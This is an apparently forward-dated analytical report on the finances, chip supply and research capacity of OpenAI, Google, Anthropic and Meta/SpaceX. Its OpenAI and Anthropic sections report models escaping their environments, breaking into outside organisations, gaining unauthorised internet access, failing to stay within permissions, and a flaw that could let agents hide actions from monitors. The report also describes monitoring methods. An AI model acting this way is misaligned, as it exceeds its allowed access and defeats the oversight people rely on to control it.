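Microsoft would find it costly to use the computing it rents to OpenAI as leverage. An analysis of Microsoft's filings suggests that around 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). A dispute could still slow OpenAI down. Before the April deal, Microsoft considered suing over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, and OpenAI had to renegotiate before it could safely sell through Amazon's cloud.

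### Revenue, losses and lenders

OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and expects $35 billion in 2026, according to Mint. Its compute costs are about $16 billion for 2025 and $50 billion for 2026, which exceed revenue by about $3 billion and $15 billion. These shortfalls are a minimum for the cash OpenAI will burn because they exclude salaries and other costs. They are also rough, since the figures come from different sources and some payments may fall in other years.

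Investors and lenders have to cover the difference, and so far they have been willing. A private funding round valued OpenAI at $1.3 trillion. The company told investors it was aiming for $446 billion in revenue in 2030, which would require growth of almost 90% a year for four years. It grew faster than that in 2026, but from a much smaller base.

OpenAI's consumer business is larger than any rival laboratory's. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and almost 100 million of them pay at least $8 a month, which comes to more than $9 billion a year. Advertising, introduced in February 2026, was bringing in $1 billion a year by August. But serving the other 1.1 billion users also takes computing power that OpenAI could otherwise use for research.

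OpenAI lost ground with business customers. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's stock-market listing, expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $53 billion in 2026. Comparing this with OpenAI's $35 billion exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic counts all sales through cloud companies as revenue while OpenAI leaves out the cloud companies' share. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled between the second and third quarters, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic. Mint notes that Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit in 2026 while OpenAI was still making heavy losses, and concludes that OpenAI needs to list its shares as soon as it can.

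Renting makes a shortage of cash more dangerous for OpenAI. A company that owns its chips can keep using them through a bad year, even if it stops buying new ones. OpenAI has to keep paying rent, and if it couldn't, the chips' owners would have a strong reason to offer them to someone else. Those owners and OpenAI's lenders could also lose money, since few other customers could take over several gigawatts at once. They would probably renegotiate before taking the chips back, but OpenAI would still have to cut back while its rivals expanded.

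### Staff who left and staff who came

OpenAI's most damaging departures were those of Anthropic's founders, who left before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for large business customers. In 2024 OpenAI also lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, who each founded their own laboratory.

Several researchers who had left with Murati, including Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, two months after Katti joined from the chipmaker Intel. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever, led research when OpenAI built Astra. The company can clearly produce leading models after losing famous people. The harm from the departures is harder to see, because the people who left took knowledge that has helped rivals catch up.

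### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in two months, both times because its models had escaped the environments meant to contain them. The first pause came after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules.

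OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model improves by trial and reward. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while the company ran smaller ones to check its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research.

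Monitoring continues to use compute after a pause, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. Automated monitors now examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems to investigate. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious violation is false, they are expected to stop the work.

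Astra's design may make it harder to monitor. According to 钛媒体, the model does part of its reasoning in internal states rather than in text, which saves tokens but leaves less for a person to read. OpenAI's monitors also look at the model's internal activity and actions, so they don't depend on its written reasoning alone.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not disclose the resumption until 23 October, three weeks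 later.

The repairs may not be complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches.

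During the second pause OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers less than two months after that decision (Playtech, *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol*, 2026).

If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and half of it still goes to research, the research half costs about $68 million a day. Leaving all the research chips idle for the 11 days would waste roughly $750 million, or 1.5% of the year's compute budget, because OpenAI pays rent whether or not it uses them. The true figure is surely lower, since OpenAI used some of those chips to test its defences.

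Lost time probably matters more than the rent. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it would have had a new flagship on sale before its rivals' autumn releases. Instead, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, a week before GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI can still reach AGI first after a delay of a few weeks, but when the leading laboratories are only months apart, a few such delays could decide which one gets there first.

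More pauses are likely if OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, is right. He wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Curi and colleagues report. If OpenAI slows down on that view and its rivals don't, it will lose ground to them.

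## Google: models, chips, cloud and data in one company

Google can be both a supplier and a rival to OpenAI because it works at nearly every layer of the industry. It designs its own AI chips, runs the data centres that hold them and rents many of them out through Google Cloud. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains the Gemini models, which are used in Search, YouTube, Android phones and the Workspace office software. But Google doesn't own chip factories or make the equipment used in them.

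DeepMind therefore doesn't have to rent computing from another company, and its parent, Alphabet, can fund much of its work with advertising revenue. Yet for much of 2026, DeepMind's best public model was weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost no chips.

### How a TPU reaches a data centre

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is built around large grids of circuits that multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, TPUs supply about three quarters of Google's compute.

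Google's engineers decide what the chip should do and design its main parts. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps turn the design into a layout that a factory can produce, contributes circuits that carry data between chips, and manages production. TSMC fabricates the processor in Taiwan. The processor then goes into a package with fast memory from companies such as SK Hynix. Assemblers build the finished chips into servers, which Google installs in its data centres.

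Google can use its TPUs to avoid Nvidia's prices and waiting lists, but it still faces TSMC's. Google and Nvidia need the same advanced production lines and the same kinds of memory. Google could probably move Broadcom's work to another company, or do more of it itself, within a chip generation or two, but it has no comparable substitute for TSMC. A blockade of Taiwan would stop Google's expansion about as surely as OpenAI's, although Google would still have the world's largest stock of working chips, which would become more valuable.

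Google has also started selling TPUs to outside companies, as TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* reports. These sales bring in money and challenge Nvidia, but they give Google less control than renting, because it can stop renting out a chip but a sold one stays in the buyer's building. Each chip sold also uses factory capacity that could have made one for DeepMind.

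### Where Google's chips go

Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used about 1.58 million, according to Epoch's estimates. DeepMind's share was therefore:

1.58 million ÷ 5 million = 32%, or about a third

DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 20% to 51% because of the uncertainty in the DeepMind estimate alone. The 5 million figure also includes chips that Google had bought but not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million H100e were in operation, which would raise DeepMind's share to 40%.

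The half that Google says goes to its cloud business includes the compute that runs Gemini for business customers, which Epoch counts as DeepMind's. Nobody outside Google knows how large that part is. The table uses an assumed figure of 0.3 million H100e for it, and the rest is calculated from the 4 million in operation.

| Use of Google's chips, end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Outside customers of Google Cloud | 1.70 |
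| DeepMind: research, training and Gemini for consumers | 1.28 |
| DeepMind: Gemini for businesses, through Google Cloud | 0.30 |
| Advertising, Search, YouTube and other internal systems | 0.72 |

If the assumed figure is too low, the last row is too low by the same amount. The internal systems in that row also generate the AI summaries above search results. On these figures, those systems use at least 0.42 million H100e, even if Gemini for businesses uses none.

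Google could in principle give all of this computing capacity to DeepMind, but it would lose a lot of money. Google Cloud had revenue of $30.7 billion and an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising brought in $82 billion and depends on systems that Google would be switching off. Google also has contracts with cloud customers. Anthropic, in which Google owns a stake, has committed to using up to a million TPUs. If these were all TPUv7s, they would equal 2.3 million H100e, more than DeepMind's total estimated use at the end of 2025.

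Giving DeepMind more of the new chips would be much easier. If Google's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's did in the year to mid-2026, it will gain about 8 million H100e, five times what DeepMind was using. DeepMind could triple its compute with 40% of that, without taking any chips from customers. But Google has to decide well in advance, because it orders chips and promises capacity long before the machines are running. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, described Google's spending to analysts as "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise".

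### Disputes inside the company

Some of Google's researchers have found it hard to get the compute they want. The best-known case is Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* says Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back with a team of his researchers. It also says Google made him a co-leader of Gemini.

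Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, in June 2026. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Shazeer said publicly that he was proud of what he and his colleagues had built at Google, and the link between the cut and his departure is an inference from the timing.

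The Journal's unnamed sources also said that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process to move compute to projects he considers important, and that Demis Hassabis had been frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. Former employees separately complained about the internal politics of getting compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Shazeer now leads research on model architecture at OpenAI, where he may well meet the same problem because researchers have to share chips with more than a billion ChatGPT users.

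### Gemini's uneven year

In *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, the forecasting company FutureSearch writes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied on model quality early in 2026. Google then went more than seven months without releasing a new model above its cheaper Flash class. Observers had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it never came out.

In August, Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu. AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reports that Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Jeff Dean, an engineer, left Google after almost three decades and co-founded a laboratory called Discovery Loop. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had already gone to Anthropic. Nolan (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis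 steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the restructuring followed the model delays and a series of prominent departures.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and went straight to Gemini 4, according to *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but at first gave access only to selected users. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

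Argon brought Google back level with OpenAI on at least one independent measure, the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten tests. Argon scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of this class, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). However, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* ranks it eighth out of 223 comparable models, on a list where one laboratory can hold several places.

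Owning the chips didn't make Google's Argon especially cheap for customers. Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. It cost $1.99 per task, less than Astra's $3.26, but only because Google was offering it at half price. At full price, it would cost $3.98. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point lower than Argon and cost about 74 cents per task.

Google prefers to cite the Vals Index, which covers fields such as finance, law and coding and weights them by their share of the American economy. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports that Argon came first with 68.9%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 67.0% and Astra on 63.1%. A two-point lead on a test Google chose to advertise is weak evidence that Argon was the best model in October. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Google has released Gemini 4 Carbon, which it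 first offered to a group of trusted cyber defenders.

### Why the largest owner has not stayed ahead

Google's lead in chips largely disappears in a comparison of laboratories instead of companies. DeepMind also needs some of its compute for other scientific research and for serving Gemini's users. But Anthropic had less compute than DeepMind and was still a leader in 2026, so compute alone can't explain which laboratories lead.

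Anthropic concentrated on coding, and Google fell behind in selling coding tools to businesses. That weakness may also have slowed Google's research, because a lab with good coding agents can build and test ideas faster. Early in the year, FutureSearch ranked Google third of five companies on research automation and cited anecdotes that Google's engineers made little use of coding agents.

Google now reports that Argon has helped raise the amount of code its agents submit by more than 35%, and has cut the share of changes that engineers have to reverse by nearly a third. It also says its Chrome team used Argon to reorganise the browser's code in weeks instead of months. These are Google's own figures, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better research. But if they are roughly right, Google has corrected one of its clearest weaknesses.

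Google's resources probably matter most when something goes wrong. The company abandoned a flagship model and lost several of its best-known researchers, but within four months of Shazeer's departure it had a model that matched OpenAI's. A laboratory that had to raise money during those months would have found it much harder to recover.

### The value of Google's data

FutureSearch ranked Google first of the five companies on data, citing Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs, and called the advantage structural and probably permanent. FutureSearch also ranked Anthropic last on data but first on models, and took this as fairly strong evidence that data matters less than people think.

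That evidence is limited because it compares five companies at one moment, and Anthropic's greatest strength was in coding, where old emails and videos help little. Developers can also create training data for coding by having a model attempt a task and checking whether the program works. FutureSearch considered Google dominant in images and video, where YouTube gives Google material that no rival can match.

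The value of the data therefore depends on the kind of AGI in question. An AI that does office work may need little of the data that only Google has. One that has to understand the physical world, as both Hassabis's definition and the Metaculus criteria require, could learn a lot from YouTube. However, Google can't use everything it stores. For example, it has promised Workspace customers not to train its general models on their documents without permission.

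### Spending and the October sell-off

Alphabet expects capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and says the total will rise significantly in 2027. It raised the 2026 forecast in July from about $190 billion. In the third quarter it spent $51.4 billion, more than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in the whole year.

Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% on 29 October in response to the quarter's results, losing more than $500 billion in value (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow*, 2026). The loss was about two and a half times the year's capital expenditure. Growth in search advertising had slowed from 17% to 12%. David Wagner, a fund manager, said investors who worry that AI will replace search "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating" (Huamani, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in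 early after-hours trading*, 2026).

Alphabet's capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion, the second quarterly shortfall in a row. But a European fine dating from 2018 accounted for $5.2 billion of the shortfall, and building up an inventory of TPUs for sale accounted for some of the rest. Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from bonds and new shares during the quarter and ended it with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. That would cover a $9.1 billion shortfall every quarter for seven years.

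A fall in the share price is therefore unlikely to stop Google's building programme soon. Shareholders also have limited power to force a change, because Brin and his co-founder Larry Page hold special shares that give them about half the votes. A long decline in search advertising would be more dangerous, since it would shrink the income that pays for the chips.

### The antitrust cases

American judges have found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology, but have refused to break it up in either case. None of the remedies directly affects its chips, its cloud business or Gemini's development.

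In the advertising case, the government wanted Google to sell AdX, an exchange where websites auction their advertising space. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to order a sale. She banned Google from tying AdX to the software websites use to manage their ads, and required it to work with rival systems. A monitor will oversee these rules for six years (National Law Review, *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*). An expert for the government estimated that one of the changes would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that this ruling and the search ruling together do very little to change Google's monopolies. The government may still appeal.

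The search case matters more for AI. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share search data with competitors and supply them with search results. He refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser, one of its main routes to users. According to Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale*, this was partly because companies such as OpenAI were already giving Google more competition.

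More than a year later, the sharing arrangements still weren't ready, and Mehta expressed concern about the delay at a hearing on 30 October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November, a technical committee told him that Google could supply results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answers on search results. AI companies could then show people Google's results but couldn't use them to improve their own models' answers, which is probably why they would want them.

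Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, Koenig reported in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (2026). Google wants to overturn the monopoly finding and the order to share data. The government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and other companies. These payments encourage them to keep Google as their default search engine. If the government wins, Apple would have less reason to favour Google, and a rival's AI assistant could take Google's place on the iPhone.

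## Anthropic: a leading developer supplied by its competitors

Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, and designs about half, by value, of the chips Anthropic has on order. Anthropic also rents chips from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, and from SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory.

### Claude's standing in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude models do best at long programming tasks, such as those in MirrorCode. Mint suggests that this strength comes from Anthropic's narrower research programme, which concentrated on writing code and operating software, while OpenAI also worked on images and voice. Outside coding, Claude has no clear lead. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra have each beaten it on broader tests that their developers cited.

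The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that people disliked three Opus models in a row and that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter. In thezvi's view, Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic back in front, but that judgement predates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of Anthropic's customers may be using Claude to catch up with the company. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. For the first nine months, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers probably include laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers.

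### Revenue, and why it is hard to compare with OpenAI's

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, but growth had been about three times as fast the quarter before. Goldman Sachs forecasts $53 billion for the year, which implies just under $20 billion in the fourth quarter and quarterly growth of 17%.

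One reason for the slowdown is that large customers are trying to spend less. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions on Claude, have been pushing their staff to use internal alternatives. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool, rose tenfold from early August.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently, so comparing the $53 billion with OpenAI's expected $35 billion requires an adjustment. If a business pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. OpenAI's method would record $80 of revenue.

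The difference matters because almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic doesn't report the cloud companies' cut separately, but includes it in sales, marketing and distribution costs, which were 19% of revenue. Even if all of that went to the cloud companies, OpenAI's method would reduce the $53 billion forecast only to about $43 billion, and Anthropic would still be ahead.

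Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of it to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money with notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders, and it had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

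The operating result is a better measure of the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The third quarter included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

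### The flotation

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. The banks that ran the sale can buy more shares, which would bring the total raised to $93.5 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

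The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares. That matched what investors had expected in the days before the sale. Trading opened at $111.50, which put the value at around $2 trillion.

AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). All six make chips or sell computing, so Anthropic will probably spend much of their money on their products. Together with the $131.8 billion that Anthropic held at the end of September, the two share sales gave it around $237 billion.

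### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic signed its first very large computing contracts in 2025, some of them with its best-known rivals. In October it signed a deal with Google for up to a million TPUs, which was due to provide more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. By then Amazon had started running Project Rainier, a network of data centres for Anthropic filled with Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. In November Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

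The contracts have since grown much larger. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The full 5 GW would be more than two and a half times the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The amounts below come from the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

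| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, from 2026 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 |
| Google and other TPU providers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | 2026–2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 |
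| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD | Over $20 billion (estimate) | First delivery 2027 |

Anthropic also leases Nvidia chips from SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion. Including that lease, Tom's Hardware puts the total at $782 billion to $807 billion, just over half of it for TPUs. A week later, Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. This figure excludes the AMD deal and the later TPU purchases because they have no fixed price.

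Anthropic can cancel most of these contracts only if the supplier breaches them or fails to deliver. It has to pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the chips. The main exception is the SpaceX lease, which either side can end at short notice from early 2027.

By cutting Anthropic off, Google or Amazon would lose one of its largest customers and reduce the value of its own stake in the company. A more realistic danger is that a supplier short of chips would put its own laboratory first when Anthropic asked for more.

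Anthropic has partly protected itself by running Claude on four families of chips: Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD. It can move work between them if one supplier is late, but its engineers have to make the software run well on each. It has also started a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it obtains chips from companies such as Broadcom and installs them in rented data centres. This gives it more control over the machines than an ordinary cloud contract but ties up more of its cash.

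### How much compute goes to research

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, its spending would pass OpenAI's around the middle of 2027.

Anthropic may already have caught up in research. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Applying that 66%, and OpenAI's roughly even split from 2025, to third-quarter spending gives:

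- Anthropic: 66% of $10 billion = $6.6 billion
- OpenAI: 50% of $12.5 billion = $6.3 billion

This comparison is rough because the $12.5 billion is a quarter of OpenAI's planned spending for the year, OpenAI's split may have changed, and Anthropic's research figure includes running Claude for its own staff. But the comparison shows how much Anthropic gains from having few free users. Free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of the year.

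The extra spending reflects higher prices as well as more chips. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand in the third quarter exceeded what it had booked. So it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

### Whether financing will limit it

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch found that other companies had taken on nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme.

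AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal, is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of TPU racks. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then has to cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Broadcom's promise makes borrowing cheaper. Most of the protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while investors who lent another $4.5 billion without protection demanded 8.5%. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of it, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid after the others.

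Google is also backing data centres where Anthropic, a rival of its own AI laboratory, will train models. Developers at five sites have borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centres. Fluidstack will rent them and supply the space to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Google has an interest in the project because the buildings will hold its TPUs.

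Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The $4.5 billion lent without protection is good evidence for this, because it shows that some investors will lend against Anthropic's promises alone.

But Anthropic's commitments are now about 18 times the size of the programme Epoch studied, and the companies that could guarantee them have large bills of their own. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported a projection of Epoch's data in which the hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If demand for AI collapsed and Anthropic couldn't pay, the guarantees would also come due when used TPU racks would sell for little and Google's cloud business would be suffering too.

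Anthropic told investors that partners might fail to raise the money for chips they had promised it, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also warned about buying too much compute. In February he said on a podcast that nothing could save a company from bankruptcy if it ordered $1 trillion worth and then earned $800 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"*.

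Anthropic isn't close to that point. About $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, roughly what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Around $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030. After spending its $237 billion of cash, it would still need about $210 billion, or roughly $50 billion a year, on top of salaries and other costs. It could probably manage that with modest growth, but keeping up with rivals that are still buying more chips would require much faster growth.

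### Whether Claude can make up for fewer chips

Anthropic's larger bet is that Claude will do much of the company's research. According to thezvi, the business plan in its prospectus centers on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

According to a progress index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude carries out the work while people supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the percentage would be too high if those models overrate Claude's contribution.

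Even an accurate 26% wouldn't mean that research was going much faster. Suppose the figure measures the time the work used to take, Claude does its share instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then speed up by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's share of the work takes time. In a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, which is consistent with a modest gain.

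Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If 45 times the code hasn't brought a lasting doubling of progress, writing code was probably not the main obstacle. Choosing good experiments and finding the chips to run them may matter more, and Claude can't do much about a shortage of chips.

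Anthropic's rivals are automating their research too. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Automation would therefore offset a shortage of compute at Anthropic only if Claude stayed clearly better at research than rivals' models. Claude's strength in coding could give it that lead, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it has one.

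### Calling for a slower race while running in it

Anthropic's models escaped control in 2026, as OpenAI's did. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

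On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

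Critics object that Anthropic is racing while it asks others to slow down. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus does contain strong warnings, including one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. But Anthropic is helping to drive the race it complains about, because it quadruples its compute spending every year and plans to automate its own research.

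Anthropic replies that slowing down has to happen across the industry. This is partly reasonable, since a single company that stopped would lose its place to others, who might be less careful. But every laboratory can use the same argument, and if they all do, none slows down. The delayed training run is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the essay, because the company gave something up by delaying it.

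On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised that it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise goes further than the position thezvi found in the prospectus, because it doesn't depend on what other companies do.

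A short pause in training might cost Anthropic less than its contracts suggest. Its commitments for the coming year average about $190 million a day, and it owes much of that whether or not it trains anything. But it has more demand than it can serve and uses the same compute for research and customers, so it could sell some of the capacity freed by a pause. A long pause would be much more expensive, because customers would leave for better models.

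Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast it. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors and could in principle insist on caution. However, thezvi points out that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them.

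## Meta and SpaceX: owners of large chip fleets with their own laboratories

Meta and SpaceX own most of the hardware their AI laboratories run on, so no cloud company can charge them more for it or give it to another customer. This has not been enough to put either company ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's models fell far behind in 2025, and SpaceX makes most of its AI revenue by renting computers to its rivals.

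### How Meta fell behind and recovered

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had capital expenditure of $72.2 billion in 2025. That April it released Llama 4, an open-weight model. Its two versions scored only 18 and 13 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

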